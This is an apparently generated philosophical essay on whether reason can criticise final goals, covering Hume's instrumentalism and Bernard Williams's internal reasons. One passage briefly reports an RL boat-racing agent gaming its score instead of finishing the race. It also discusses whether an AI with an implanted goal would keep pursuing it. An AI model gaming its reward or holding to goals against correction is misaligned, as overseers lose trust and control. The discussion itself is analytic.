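# Can Reason Criticise Final Goals? Instrumentalism, Internal Reasons and Implanted AI Goals

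## What does it mean to say that reason can only serve our goals?

Instrumentalists hold that practical reason, which is reasoning about what to do, assesses only how well a person's actions and plans serve the things she ultimately wants. On this view, she can discover by reasoning how to get those things, or that the means she picked were bad, but not that she ultimately wants the wrong things. Fehige (2001), in *Instrumentalism*, says that people can be more or less rational in how they pursue their ends, but that the ends themselves are neither rational nor irrational.

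Philosophers usually call the view Humean, after the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume, though they disagree about whether he held it. Tasset (2025), in *Humean Rationality*, is among those who think Hume's theory was richer. Fehige lists Aristotle, Max Weber and John Rawls among the view's sympathisers, but warns that some names on the list are borderline cases.

Much of the interest in the view comes from its implications for morality. Suppose a man can cheat his business partner without risk or harm to anything he wants. If practical rationality consists only of finding means to ends, he makes no mistake in reasoning when he cheats. His partner can call him dishonest but not irrational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) describes this as a threat to the "rational authority" of morality.

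### Final and instrumental goals

A man sets his alarm for five in the morning so that he can catch the first train, which gets him to the hospital when visiting starts. He wants to be there then so that he can sit with his sister, who is recovering from an operation. She hates being alone on the ward, and he wants her not to be miserable. He isn't trying to get anything further by this.

One of his final goals is that she not be miserable, meaning that he pursues this for its own sake. (Writers also call a final goal a final end, ultimate end or terminal goal.) Catching the train is an instrumental goal, which he pursues only because it helps him achieve another goal. If the hospital moved visiting to the afternoon, he would happily sleep until eight. A goal can be both kinds at once, as catching the train would be if he also loved early trains.

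"Means" here includes parts and preconditions of an end, as well as tools and causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts playing one measure of a sonata as a means to playing the sonata, and registering for a conference as a means to attending it. So sitting at the bedside may be a means to comforting the sister even if comforting her simply consists in sitting there.

The economist Herbert Simon, who won the Nobel Prize in 1978 for his research on decision-making in organisations, thought that the chain of questions stops wherever people stop it. *Simon and Knight* (Spender, 2024) quotes a passage in which he says that reasoning can begin only after someone has supplied premises, including "a set of should's, or values to be achieved". Anyone who tries to justify those values by logic needs further values as premises, and must take those for granted too.

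Simon drew the instrumentalist conclusion in *Reason in Human Affairs* (1983). He wrote that reason is "wholly instrumental" and cannot give us a destination, and that "at best it can tell us how to get there" (quoted in Smus's reader's notes, *Reason in Human Affairs by Herbert Simon*). Bertrand Russell had been blunter in the preface to *Human Society in Ethics and Politics* (1954). He wrote that "reason" means "the choice of the right means to an end that you wish to achieve" and has no bearing on which ends to choose.

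The two statements differ slightly, because Simon went on to allow that reason can contribute a little about ends, while Russell allowed it no role there. Russell also presented his claim as the plain meaning of the word "reason", which makes it a weak argument against anyone who uses the word more widely. A philosopher who believes that cruelty is contrary to reason disagrees with Russell about what reasoning can do, and a definition can't settle that disagreement.

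### Three theses that go by Hume's name

Russell made a second claim in the same paragraph. Desires, emotions and passions, he wrote, are the only possible causes of action, and reason merely regulates them. If he wants to fly to New York, reasoning steers him away from the plane to Constantinople, but it is the wish to be in New York that gets him to the airport. This is a claim about what sets people in motion. It is easy to slide from it to a claim about what they ought to do, or about which of them are irrational, and a good deal of writing on the subject does slide. Three theses need separating:

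- The Humean theory of motivation: belief alone never moves anyone to act, and some desire is always necessary.
- The Humean theory of reasons: what an agent has reason to do depends on what the agent desires.
- Instrumentalism: practical reason assesses only how well actions and instrumental goals serve final goals, so that nobody is irrational merely for having one final goal rather than another.

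Many people hold all three views, which are compatible, but a person can accept any one of them without the others. Suppose a man sees a child fall off a bicycle, doesn't care, and walks on.

Suppose a man sees that a child is hurt and walks past. Someone who accepts only the Humean theory of motivation will say that he didn't stop because he had no desire to help, even though he believed the child was hurt. Since that theory is only about psychology, she can still insist that the child's pain gave him a reason to stop, whatever he wanted, and that a fully rational person would have wanted to help.

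Now suppose someone accepts only the Humean theory of reasons. She may think that a bare belief, such as "I ought to stop", can sometimes get a person to turn round with no desire behind it. Yet if stopping would have served nothing that this man wanted, then on her view he had no reason to stop. She can reject instrumentalism as well. A collector who wants every banknote whose serial number ends in seven has a reason to go through his change, she might say, since he wants them, and he is still irrational to want them for their own sake. It's an unusual combination, but there is no contradiction in it. (The best-known modern thesis in the Humean family about reasons is Bernard Williams's, which ties an agent's reasons to what the agent already cares about.)

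Instrumentalism without the other two is perhaps the least familiar position. It depends on a distinction that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts at the start of the subject, between what would make a person's attitudes fit together and what the person has reason to do. Its example is a madman whose strongest desire is to start a nuclear war and who knows that pressing a certain button will start one. If he intends to press it, his attitudes fit together perfectly. He has a reason to press it if reasons come from desires, but presumably not if they come from what is valuable independently of anyone's desires. So a philosopher can use the word "irrational" only for attitudes that clash, agree that the madman's do not, and still think he has every reason not to press the button. She would likewise say that the man who walked past the child ignored a good reason but was not irrational.

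Even if all reasons depend on desires, an intention can fit a person's desires and beliefs without his having a reason to act on it. In another of the encyclopedia's cases, a person wants a gin and tonic and believes that the bottle in front of him holds gin, but it holds petrol. His intention to mix it with tonic and drink it fits his desire and his belief. He has no reason to drink it if reasons depend on desires and the facts, but he does have one if they depend on desires and his beliefs about the facts. The Humean theory of reasons is therefore a family of theories, and calling the drinker "rational" leaves open whether he should drink.

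### What rational immunity protects

Instrumentalists are committed to the claim that no final goal is irrational merely because of what it aims at, which we can call rational immunity. The word "merely" matters because most Humeans allow two kinds of criticism of a desire, both of which depend on something other than the desire's object.

A desire may rest on a false belief. The drinker's desire for the contents of the bottle is an easy case, because it is instrumental and he loses it once he smells the petrol. Final goals can also rest on false beliefs. Someone may want, for its own sake, to honour a heroic ancestor whom a great-aunt invented. When he learns the truth, there is nobody for him to honour. The criticism applies to his belief that the ancestor existed, and Hume thought that, strictly speaking, only the belief is ever at fault.

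Russell held that aims cannot be irrational unless they are impossible to realise. In such cases, the mistake seems to lie in a belief about the aim. A person who tries to square the circle with ruler and compass normally believes, wrongly, that it can be done. If he knows that it is impossible and merely wishes it were otherwise, it's hard to see what he has got wrong.

Desires can also conflict with one another. In Russell's examples, a man wants to get drunk tonight and to have his wits about him tomorrow morning, or wants to spend more than he earns and stay solvent. Pointing out such a conflict is a real criticism, and people often resent it, but the criticism applies to the combination of desires rather than to either one alone. The spender can learn from arithmetic that he cannot have both things, but not which to give up. To decide that, he has to consider how much he cares about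 each, which is one more fact about his desires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a smoker in a similar position. He most wants health, but out of habit he intends to smoke a cigarette and so intends to light it. Lighting it fits his intention to smoke, but that intention conflicts with what he most wants.

The criticism no longer applies to either desire if the person who has it has true beliefs and no competing wants. A man who has no plans for tomorrow and fully understands what whisky does can want to get drunk without being irrational. According to rational immunity, the same is true of every final goal, however trivial or vile.

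Instrumentalism allows for kinds of practical irrationality other than clashes between means and ends, and an instrumentalist would be unwise to deny that they exist. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, a person also seems incoherent if she refuses to intend what she believes she ought to do, or if she intends two things that she believes she cannot both do. Instrumentalists must also explain where reasons for ends come from, because if nobody had a reason for any end, there would be no reasons to pass from ends to means. Most answer that these reasons come from a person's desires. This is the Humean theory of reasons, so an instrumentalist who rejects that theory needs a different answer.

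### Four questions about a goal

A retired clerk might want, for its own sake, to visit every railway station in Britain. An instrumentalist will say that this goal isn't open to rational criticism, provided the clerk has his facts right and pursuing it doesn't wreck anything else he cares about.

Whether the goal can be justified is a separate question, though it is easy to assume that reason approves of a goal it cannot criticise. The clerk can justify buying a rail pass by citing his goal, but he has no further goal to cite in defence of that one. The consistent instrumentalist says that reason neither supports nor opposes the goal. Someone who believes in values independent of desire may think the goal has a modest justification, or that it has none and the clerk should take up something better.

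Thinking can also cause the goal to change. On a wet evening in Crewe, the clerk thinks about the four hundred stations still to go and loses the wish without having refuted it. Instrumentalists can accept this, since a train of thought can affect a person's desires without being an argument for or against them.

Some cases are harder to classify. Fehige takes one from the philosopher Henry Richardson, about a politician who plans to help homeless people because it will look good to voters. Thinking the plan through, he sees how appalling their situation is. Using them for a campaign now disgusts him, and he wants to help them whether or not he wins. Richardson says that deliberation has given him a new final goal. Fehige replies that deliberation has shown him what his goals were all along. He asks in what sense you ever wanted something if merely grasping what it is makes you stop wanting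 it.

The reply has some force, but it depends on Fehige's account of desire, on which to want something is, roughly, to be pleased at the thought of it once you have it fully in mind. Anyone who thinks a desire is whatever steers behaviour will say that the politician's earlier goal was real, because it shaped how he ran his campaign. Fehige agrees with Richardson about what the politician should now do, and his change of course would have looked the same to an onlooker on either description.

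Whether a goal will last depends on the habits and boredoms of the mind that has it, and on what happens to that mind. The clerk's goal may be beyond rational criticism and still disappear soon. A gambler's hope of beating the roulette wheel rests on an error that a friend could explain in ten minutes, yet he can keep that hope for forty years. To conclude that a goal will stay because reasoning cannot show it is mistaken, we need a further premise about what else could dislodge it.

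That gap matters for a claim about artificial intelligence. Suppose a program ranks possible plans by a score and carries out the top one. Something like this happens in reinforcement learning, a training method in which an agent learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward that defines which events count as good or bad for it (Gabriel 2020, *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*). One such agent, trained on a boat-racing game, went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race. If someone gives the program an implanted goal by replacing its score, perhaps by editing its internals, could its own reasoning lead it to reject the new score? The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) cites Hume's view that no passion can be rationally derived, and takes it to mean that a generally intelligent AI will use its intelligence to achieve its goals rather than conclude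 that they are pointless. But this is a forecast of what a machine will do, whereas Hume's view concerns what reason can establish. How well a single replaceable score describes the systems people now use is also uncertain. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that language models give answers that imply different and even inconsistent values depending on the prompt, and that no single utility function (one scale on which every outcome gets a number) could capture the many values in the texts they learn from.

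## What did Hume argue about reason and the passions?

Hume's arguments about reason and desire come mostly from two short sections of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), one on the will and one on morals. He was arguing against philosophers, including Samuel Clarke and William Wollaston, who thought that people are virtuous to the extent that reason governs their passions. ("Passion" was his word for desires, aversions and emotions such as grief, hope and anger.) Piper (1988), in *Hume on Rational Final Ends*, explains that Clarke thought right actions fit their circumstances somewhat as quantities fit a proportion, while Wollaston thought that a wrong action contradicts itself. Both believed that a person could work out by reason alone which actions are right, and that recognising an action as right obliged her to do it.

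### Reasoning gives no impulse

Hume, in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, sets out to prove that reason alone never moves the will, and that it never opposes a passion in directing the will. His argument has six steps:

1. All reasoning either compares ideas, as mathematics does, or works out from experience what causes what.
2. Comparing ideas moves nobody by itself. A merchant adds up his accounts with someone because he wants to know what sum will settle the debt, so the arithmetic affects what he does only by informing his judgement about causes and effects.
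3. Working out causes and effects moves nobody by itself either. The prospect of pleasure or pain makes a person want or shun something, and the wanting then spreads to whatever she finds will bring it about. If she is indifferent to both the cause and the effect, learning that they are connected does nothing to her.
4. So reason alone never produces an action or an act of will.
5. Only a contrary impulse can hold back the impulse of a passion, and anything that could supply a contrary impulse could also have produced an action if it had been working alone.
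6. So reason cannot oppose a passion either.

The third step is the most persuasive. Suppose a woman reads that a lake freezes every November. She may start looking for her skates if she loves skating, but she will just keep reading if she doesn't care about skating, ice or the safety of people who might fall through it. Her belief is the same in both cases, so whether she acts seems to depend on what she wants.

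The fifth step rules out the objection that reason can veto an action even though it can't start one. Hume's most famous sentence follows almost at once: reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". The "ought" is puzzling, since all six steps are about what causes what.

Hume answers the objection that people often seem to feel reason holding them back by arguing that one passion is restraining another. A man might write a furious letter to his brother, sleep on it, and throw it away. He would probably say that reason stopped him, but on Hume's account it was a calm passion. Calm passions include benevolence, love of life, kindness to children and a general appetite for what is good. People mistake them for reasoning because both involve little feeling. What we call strength of mind is the habit of letting the calm passions prevail over the violent ones. A calm passion can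 still be strong enough to govern most of what someone does.

This is a good explanation of the discarded letter, but it doesn't prove that reason is never the cause in such cases. Clarke could instead say that the man saw it would be wrong to send the letter, and that seeing this stopped him. To choose between the two descriptions, we have to go back to the premises.

Millgram (1995), in *Was Hume a Humean?*, thinks that the first premise begs the question. Someone who believes that people can reason their way to new intentions will say that this is a third kind of reasoning, alongside the mathematical and the empirical, which Hume has left out. Zimmerman (2007), in *Hume’s Reasons*, is more sympathetic. He takes Hume to argue that reason cannot produce action on its own because its function is to represent things accurately. On this reading, Hume gives an argument and not just a list of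 kinds of reasoning, though Clarke would presumably ask why reason has only that function.

### A passion cannot be false

Hume's second argument concerns what reason could object to in a passion. He gives it first in the section on the will and again, more fully, in the section on morals. There Hume, in *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, supplies the definition of reason that the argument needs:

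1. Reason is the discovery of truth or falsehood.
2. Truth is agreement, and falsehood disagreement, with the real relations of ideas or with matters of fact.
3. A passion is "an original existence", which copies nothing and so represents nothing.
4. So a passion can neither agree nor disagree with anything in the required way, and is neither true nor false.
5. So a passion can be neither contrary to reason nor in conformity with it.

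To illustrate the third step, Hume says that when he is angry he no more refers to some other object than when he is thirsty, or sick, or over five feet tall. His anger can no more be refuted than his height can. In the later section he extends the conclusion from passions to volitions and actions. If the argument works, none of these can be reasonable or unreasonable, so a kind man's wish to help his neighbours is no more reasonable than a cruel man's wish to hurt them.

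Hume allows two senses in which people can call a passion unreasonable. Someone may hope for or fear a thing that doesn't exist, or may choose means that won't achieve her end because she has misjudged causes and effects. In both cases he puts the fault in the judgement. His example is a man who longs for a fruit because he thinks it delicious, and who stops longing for it once somebody convinces him that it isn't. The later version of this example widens the first sense a little, because the fruit exists and the mistake is about how it tastes. There Hume says that a man can make one error about the fruit and a second about how to reach it, and that no third error can enter into reasoning about actions. He also says that calling passions unreasonable because of such errors is a "figurative and improper" way of speaking.

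Hume argues that a passion involving neither error is not contrary to reason, and he gives three examples to show how far this claim extends. It is not contrary to reason, he says, for him to prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of his finger, to choose his own total ruin to spare a complete stranger some slight uneasiness, or to prefer what he acknowledges to be his lesser good to his greater.

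People usually quote the first example, but the third is the most awkward for many who call themselves Humeans. On Hume's account, a man who prefers what he knows to be his lesser good makes no mistake of reason. This gives no support to economists who think that rational people pursue their own greatest good. Hume explains that a trivial pleasure may move us more than a greater one because of its circumstances, just as a one-pound weight can lift a hundred pounds because of where it sits on a machine.

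Hume writes that actions can be "laudable or blameable" but not reasonable or unreasonable, so he could still condemn destroying the world. He also thought errors of reason were mostly innocent. A man who misjudges how a fruit will taste deserves sympathy, and nobody thinks worse of his character.

### Does the argument work?

Piper attacks the third step. People hope for something, grieve over someone and fear a dog. She doubts that we could even tell grief from fear without mentioning what each is about, since a knotted stomach and a racing heart go with both. So either passions represent things, or a judgement always accompanies them.

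Piper is surely right that a desire is about something in a way that a person's height is not. But a desire can be about something without being true or false. If a man wants a quiet house and his house is noisy, his desire isn't mistaken, though a belief that the house is quiet would be. He'll want to change the house rather than the desire. Hume could give up the comparison with being five feet tall and keep the fourth step. Piper's own conclusion is also modest. Her point lets us fault only desires whose objects contradict themselves, such as a wish to be fashionably thin while eating Black Forest torte on demand. She says this requires only that an end be possible, not that it be rational.

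The problem is the move from the fourth step to the fifth. Since a passion is neither true nor false, reason cannot find it false. But to conclude that reason cannot assess it in any other way, we need the first step to mean that discovering truth is the *only* thing reason does. Yet we criticise people's reasoning for faults other than falsehood. Somebody who believes that every train is cancelled and concludes that the 9.40 is running has made an invalid inference, whether or not the conclusion is true.

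Hume can answer that we object to invalid inferences because they can lead us from true beliefs to false ones, so truth is still the standard, though indirectly. His opponent would do better with a case in which no one's beliefs are at fault. A woman intends to be in both Leeds and Dover at noon. She knows how far apart they are and has no false beliefs about trains, yet she keeps both intentions. Most people would call her unreasonable and find the fault in her intentions.

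Hume can refuse to use the word and say only that she has two passions, and that she will either act on one of them or miss both appointments. But then his conclusion depends on what he has decided to call reason, which was also the weakness of Russell's definition. Millgram makes a similar complaint about the first step, the claim that reason deals only in truth and falsehood. He argues that someone seriously considering whether practical reasoning exists has no cause to grant this claim, because it already leaves out the process of correctly arriving at an intention.

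Still, the woman with two appointments doesn't give Clarke what he wanted, because her fault, like that of Russell's spender, lies only in the combination. A critic can reject the inference from "neither true nor false" to "beyond rational criticism" and still have no example of a single final goal that is irrational because of what it aims at. If Hume's argument fails, the claim that final goals are immune to rational criticism is unproved but not refuted.

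### Moving people and judging them

Zimmerman finds two theses in Hume's remark that reason is the slave of the passions. The causal thesis is that reason cannot cause action without the passions. The evaluative thesis is that it is improper to judge actions by whether they are reasonable.

He points out that the first thesis does not entail the second. Reason might be unable to move anyone to act and still supply a standard that actions meet or fail, just as the rules of grammar don't make anyone speak, yet what people say can be ungrammatical. Someone who accepts the causal thesis could even say that some people have every reason to change their ways and that nothing in them will ever bring them to do it.

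So Hume needs more than the six steps about impulses to show that actions are never unreasonable. In *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason* he relies on the argument that passions and actions represent nothing, which he says proves "directly" that actions don't owe their merit to conformity with reason. He uses the inertness of reason to argue separately that the rules of morality are not conclusions of reason, because morals excite passions and produce or prevent actions, and reason alone can do neither. If something can be neither true nor false and still be assessed by reason, the evaluative thesis loses its main support, but the causal thesis may survive.

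Zimmerman thinks Hume was barely committed to the evaluative thesis. On his reading, Hume's positive theory traces our evaluative judgements to reason working with sympathy or humanity, so people have reasons to be prudent and to be moral that do not depend on serving some further end.

### What did Hume think he had shown?

Many philosophers have read Hume as an instrumentalist. Piper does, and she draws on the *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751) as well as the *Treatise*. In the later book Hume says that reason can never account for the ultimate ends of action, which "recommend themselves entirely to the sentiments and affections". She traces the thought to Francis Hutcheson, who had argued that if we needed a reason of this kind for every end, there would be no ultimate ends, and we would want one thing for the sake of another for ever. (She doesn't mean the attribution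 as a compliment. She thinks the view leaves us unable to say what is irrational about a man who wants only to howl at the moon in the evenings.)

Millgram thinks Hume was not an instrumentalist. An instrumentalist thinks that a person who ignores the conclusions of means-end reasoning is irrational. But Hume's arguments, if valid, show that there is no practical reasoning at all, because an intention to take the means to an end is no more true or false than the desire for the end. Suppose a man wants a persimmon, knows there is one on top of the refrigerator, wants nothing else more, and feels no inclination to reach for it. An instrumentalist would say he is plainly irrational, but on Millgram's reading of Hume he has made no mistake.

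Jean Hampton came to the same conclusion in the same year. In a passage quoted in Kong's *Hume and Practical Reason* (2013), she discusses someone who fails to pursue his ends because he has no desire to do what they require. She says he "violates no rational standards of action", since on this view there are no such standards.

Hume's text mostly supports them. He lists the ways in which we can loosely call a passion unreasonable, and the one about means covers only people who are *wrong* about the means. The man with the persimmon isn't wrong about anything, and Hume has said that there is no third error. Hume also says our passions yield to reason as soon as we see that the means won't work, but Millgram takes this as a description of human psychology. Most of us do stop wanting to go to the shop when we remember that it has run out of ripe persimmons. On Millgram's reading, someone who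 still wanted to go would merely be unusual.

Some defenders of the instrumentalist reading stress Hume's claim that reason *alone* is inert, and take him to mean only that practical reasoning needs a desire among its premises. Millgram replies that almost all reasoning needs premises, so this would not distinguish practical reasoning from other kinds. Radcliffe (1997), in *Kantian Tunes on a Humean Instrument*, offers a better defence. She argues that instrumentalism need not include a Kantian command of reason to take the necessary means to one's ends. On her reading of Hume, practical reasoning begins with one motivating feeling and ends with another, and people use reason to work out how to get what they want.

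Much of this disagreement is about how much "instrumentalism" requires. If it means that practical reason *assesses* actions by how well they serve final goals, then Millgram and Hampton are right about these two sections of the *Treatise*. The dispute also matters to modern instrumentalists. Millgram remarks that arguments for instrumentalism are hard to find, and that people notice this less because they assume Hume has already provided some. But if Hume's argument that passions represent nothing protects a person's final goals from rational criticism, it also protects his failure to pursue them. An instrumentalist who wants to exempt only the goals needs another argument, a difficulty that the Kantian philosopher Christine Korsgaard has pressed.

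A third group of readers finds standards for ends elsewhere in Hume. Our feelings vary with our position. We care more about a pleasure that is close at hand than about a greater one next year, and we warm more to a statesman who serves our own country than to one who served another long ago. In the third book of the *Treatise*, Hume says that we correct for this by taking up "some steady and general points of view", much as we correct for distance when judging size. In the *Enquiry* he attributes much human misery to the preference for near pleasures, which sounds like criticism of what people want.

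Tasset restated this reading in 2025, chiefly against John Rawls, who said in his lectures on the history of moral philosophy that Hume only describes how people deliberate and has no view about how they should. Tasset points out that, even on Rawls's reading, deliberation in Hume can make a vague desire definite, decide the order in which to satisfy competing desires, and give weights to final ends that conflict. Tasset thinks that weighing liberty against security, for example, takes more than information about causes. He puts most emphasis on Hume's "judicious spectator", who sets aside his own interests and considers a person's character from a common point of view. Tasset takes this to be a theory of how to judge ends, and so a normative theory of practical reason.

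Piper had set out a version of this reading in detail in order to reject it. She agrees that Hume describes regular ways in which calm passions and social habits steady our judgement, but she argues that a regular connection does not make the things it connects rational. Litmus paper changes colour in acid according to a law that we can discover by reasoning, but nobody thinks this makes the colour rational. She also points out that when Hume says "reason requires such an impartial conduct", he explains in the same passage that by "reason" he means "a general calm determination of the passions".

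Tasset concedes a good part of this. He accepts that deliberation alone can neither arouse nor remove a passion, and says the passions are the only source of rational norms. He also discusses Hume's "sensible knave", who generally follows the rules of justice but breaks them when he can safely profit. Tasset admits that we have no direct rational argument against the knave, and suggests designing institutions under which he could expect to lose by cheating.

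The third reading is right that Hume had standards for ends and thought people should use them. He can say, from the general point of view, that a man who would let the world perish to avoid a scratch on his finger has a monstrous character. Kong goes further and argues that, for Hume, practical reasoning means putting shared values into words, and that readers miss this because they expect reason to issue commands. That would be a good use of "reason", but it isn't the strict one Hume relies on in the two famous sections. The difference matters when someone doesn't share the values. If this man has no sympathy for anyone, the general point of view explains why the rest of us condemn him, but it doesn't show him any error in his thinking.

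## Does every reason depend on what the agent already cares about?

On Hume's view, a man who would let the world perish to avoid a scratch on his finger makes no mistake. The man's critics may answer that he has a reason to care about other people even if nothing in him responds to it. The English philosopher Bernard Williams (1929–2003) thought such answers were bluff. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* treats his view of reasons as his most important positive thesis.

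Williams (1979), in *Internal and External Reasons*, distinguishes two ways to read a sentence like "Anna has a reason to sell the house." If it refers to an internal reason, it is false unless selling would serve some motive of Anna's. If it refers to an external reason, it could be true whatever her motives are. Williams concludes that people have only internal reasons.

### What goes into a motivational set

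The simplest account of internal reasons is that a person has a reason to do something if and only if doing it will satisfy some desire of hers. Williams calls this the sub-Humean model, because Hume's own views were more complicated. He thinks it is too simple, and he repairs it by assembling four propositions. They use his term for everything in a person that can move her to act, her motivational set (he writes it S):

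- A claim that someone has an internal reason is false if her motivational set lacks an appropriate element.
- An element of the set gives her no reason for an action if the element itself depends on a false belief, or if she is wrong to think that the action would help to satisfy it.
- She may believe she has an internal reason when she has none, and she may have one without knowing it.
- She can discover her internal reasons by deliberating.

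The proposition about false beliefs comes from Williams's own example of a man who wants gin and mistakes petrol for it. Williams says the man has no reason to drink the petrol, even though his wish for gin and his belief about the bottle would explain why he drank it. Williams takes this view because he wants his account to cover what it is rational for people to do as well as why they do it.

A person can also have a reason without knowing it. She may be unaware of some fact that would move her if she knew it. Williams adds that the fact must bear fairly closely and immediately on what she is doing, since otherwise we would say only that she *would* have a reason if she knew. He doesn't say exactly how close it must be. She may also be unaware of something in her own motivational set. But an unconscious wish can explain what someone does without giving him a reason to do it. For example,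 a man may keep mislaying his wedding ring because he unconsciously wishes to leave his wife. The wish gives him no reason to mislay the ring, because losing it isn't a way of leaving her.

Williams often uses "desire" for anything in an agent's motivational set, but warns that the word can mislead, because the set also contains dispositions to evaluate things, patterns of emotional reaction, personal loyalties and long-term projects. None of these has to be selfish. A father's loyalty to his daughter can give him a reason to drive four hundred miles when she falls ill, even if he dreads the drive.

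Needs are harder to reconcile with Williams's view. Suppose a man needs some medicine but says, consistently and persuasively, that he has no interest in preserving his health. If he has no false beliefs and no deliberation from his other motives could make him want to get well, Williams accepts that he has no internal reason to take the medicine. Many readers will find this hard to accept. Williams points out that the example requires many assumptions, and that we could rarely know they were true of anyone. When we tell such a man that he has a reason to take his medicine, we usually think that at some level he must want to be well.

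### What deliberation can do

On the sub-Humean model, agents deliberate only about what will cause what. Williams says that finding out that one thing causes another isn't by itself practical reasoning, a point he credits to Aurel Kolnai, and he gives several examples of what practical reasoning does include.

Suppose a woman has a free year before she starts a new job. She wants to see Japan and to look after her mother, who is having an operation. She can look for the cheapest or pleasantest way of doing either. She can try to do both in turn, looking after her mother in spring and visiting Japan in autumn. If the dates clash and she can't move them, she has to consider which matters more to her. Williams adds that this weighing doesn't mean measuring how much of a single commodity, such as pleasure, each supplies.

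She may also have an aim that is too vague to act on, such as having an entertaining evening, and need to decide what would count as achieving it. If she settles on a concert, the concert will be the entertaining evening rather than a cause of it. An instrumentalist who counts parts of an end as means to it can say something similar, as we saw with the sonata. But this woman still has to work out what exactly she wants, while the pianist already knows which notes make up the sonata.

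Imagination can also change what she wants. She may think in detail about three months alone in a country whose language she can't read and find that she no longer wants to go. A friend's description of a walk along the coast may give her a wish she never had. Williams counts both as effects of deliberation, and concludes that we shouldn't think of the motivational set as "statically given", since deliberation can add to it and remove from it. This would also cover the politician who planned to use homeless people for a campaign and came to care about them. Williams doesn't need to decide whether the politician acquired a new goal or discovered an old one, because in either case he did so by imagining their situation properly.

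Williams thinks there is no precise point at which imagination stops being reasoning. He sees "no fixed boundaries on the continuum from rational thought to inspiration and conversion", and he regards this vagueness as a merit of his account, though it will cause problems for him later.

### Owen Wingrave and the army

Williams takes his main example from a story by Henry James. Owen Wingrave's family insist that he join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life and has no motivation to enlist. His family might say that there is a reason for him to enlist. They would still say this if they learned that no amount of deliberation from his own motives would lead him to do so, so they must mean an external reason.

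The argument against external reasons starts from the idea that people can act for reasons. If family tradition is a reason for Owen to enlist, he could enlist for that reason, and it would be part of the correct explanation of what he did. But an external reason is supposed to hold even when the agent has no motive to act on it. According to Owen's family, the reason was there all the time he was refusing to enlist, so its existence alone can't explain why he later gave in. Something in his psychology must have changed, and the obvious candidate is that he came to believe what his family had been telling him.

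Williams grants that such a belief could move Owen to act. But once Owen believes that family honour is a reason to enlist, he is disposed to respond to it. That disposition is part of his motivational set, so he now has an *internal* reason. To see what was special about the external reason, we have to look at how he could have come to believe in it.

Owen's family might give such a rousing speech at dinner that he came both to believe he had a reason to enlist and to want to enlist. But someone who believes in external reasons will want Owen to acquire the motive because he comes to believe he has the reason, and to believe this because he is considering the matter correctly. So Williams argues that she must be claiming, roughly, that if Owen deliberated rationally, he would come to want to enlist, *whatever motives he started with*.

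But Owen has no motive from which he could deliberate to the new motive to enlist. If he had one, he would have had an internal reason to enlist from the start. Williams sees no way that a motive could be rationally connected to Owen's earlier motives without that connection making the reason internal. He finds it very plausible that all external reason claims are false.

One possible reply is that every rational person has a general wish to do whatever there is reason to do, and that this wish moves Owen once he believes he has a reason to enlist. Williams considers this reply and answers that it only postpones the problem, because we still need to know what Owen has come to believe. If he has come to believe that rational deliberation would make him want to enlist, we still have to ask how that could be true.

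Williams has no objection if Owen's family call him inconsiderate or selfish, or say that everyone would be happier if he felt differently, but he does object if they call him irrational. In later work he also suggested that telling someone he has a reason may give him one. Miranda Fricker has developed this idea, as Queloz (2024) describes in *Internalism from the ethnographic stance*. If Owen wants his family's respect, hearing what they expect of him may give him the motive that makes their claim true.

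### Why this is weaker than instrumentalism

Williams concludes his paper by saying that we can define notions of rationality that aren't purely about means and ends. But he thinks we can't define one that makes what it is rational for a person to do wholly independent of their existing motivations.

The first of these answers, which people often miss, separates Williams from the instrumentalist. He claims that a person has a reason only if a sound deliberative route, meaning correct reasoning, leads to it from something in her motivational set. That reasoning may involve much more than information about means. Elijah Millgram, who does read Williams as an instrumentalist, admits that the label would probably have surprised Williams.

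The retired clerk who wants to visit every railway station in Britain might picture the next six years honestly, with his wife at home and himself on a platform in Crewe, and find that he no longer wants to go on. An instrumentalist can say that the clerk's thoughts caused him to lose the goal. Williams can add that the clerk had a reason to give it up and discovered that reason by deliberating. The reason came from his other motivations, perhaps his loyalty to his wife or his contempt for people who waste their time.

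Williams's thesis leaves room for anyone to revise their final goals, but it implies that criticism of those goals must start from something already in the agent's motivational set. If a second clerk has no loyalties that stations interfere with, and he imagines his future perfectly and still likes it, Williams has no grounds for criticising his goal. The man who prefers the world's destruction to a scratched finger might be in the same position. Williams denies that there is any goal that every possible agent would have a reason to drop, whatever else was in the agent's set. He leaves open whether a given agent can reason his way out of a given goal, since this depends on what else the agent cares about and on how generously we understand deliberation. Human beings care about more than one thing, but someone with a single final goal and nothing else in his motivational set would have very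 little to reason from.

The thesis is also weaker than it looks as a claim about where reasons come from. Sobel (2001), in *Explanation, Internalism, and Reasons for Action*, compares motives to the groundhog that Americans watch on Groundhog Day. If it goes back into its hole, they expect six more weeks of winter, but nobody thinks it causes the cold. Similarly, what we would want after sound deliberation might reliably indicate our reasons without making them reasons. A philosopher who thinks cruelty is bad independently of anyone's desires could therefore accept Williams's condition, as long as she also thought that everyone who deliberated soundly would turn against cruelty. Sobel believes Williams himself meant something stronger, that our motives give us our reasons, but the condition alone doesn't establish this.

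### Does the argument assume what it sets out to prove?

Many of Williams's critics think his argument goes wrong, though they disagree about where. Cohon (1986), in *Are External Reasons Impossible?*, locates the error in his premise that only something that motivates an agent can explain what he intentionally does. This is obviously true if "something that motivates" means whatever inside the agent caused him to act. But the argument needs it to mean an element of his motivational set that the action serves, which makes the premise controversial. Cohon describes a man who makes himself a packed lunch, as he does every evening, although he knows that he is eating in a restaurant the next day. He makes the lunch on purpose and we can explain why, but it serves nothing that he wants.

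Williams could reply that a habit is a disposition, and that his motivational set is broad enough to include it. Cohon anticipates this reply and objects that broadening the set leaves Williams with less to disagree with his opponents about. If even a belief about what one has reason to do can count as an element, then someone who thinks that reasons rest on beliefs alone is on Williams's side. If Williams limits the set to desires and aims, he really disagrees with his opponents, but his argument is much less plausible.

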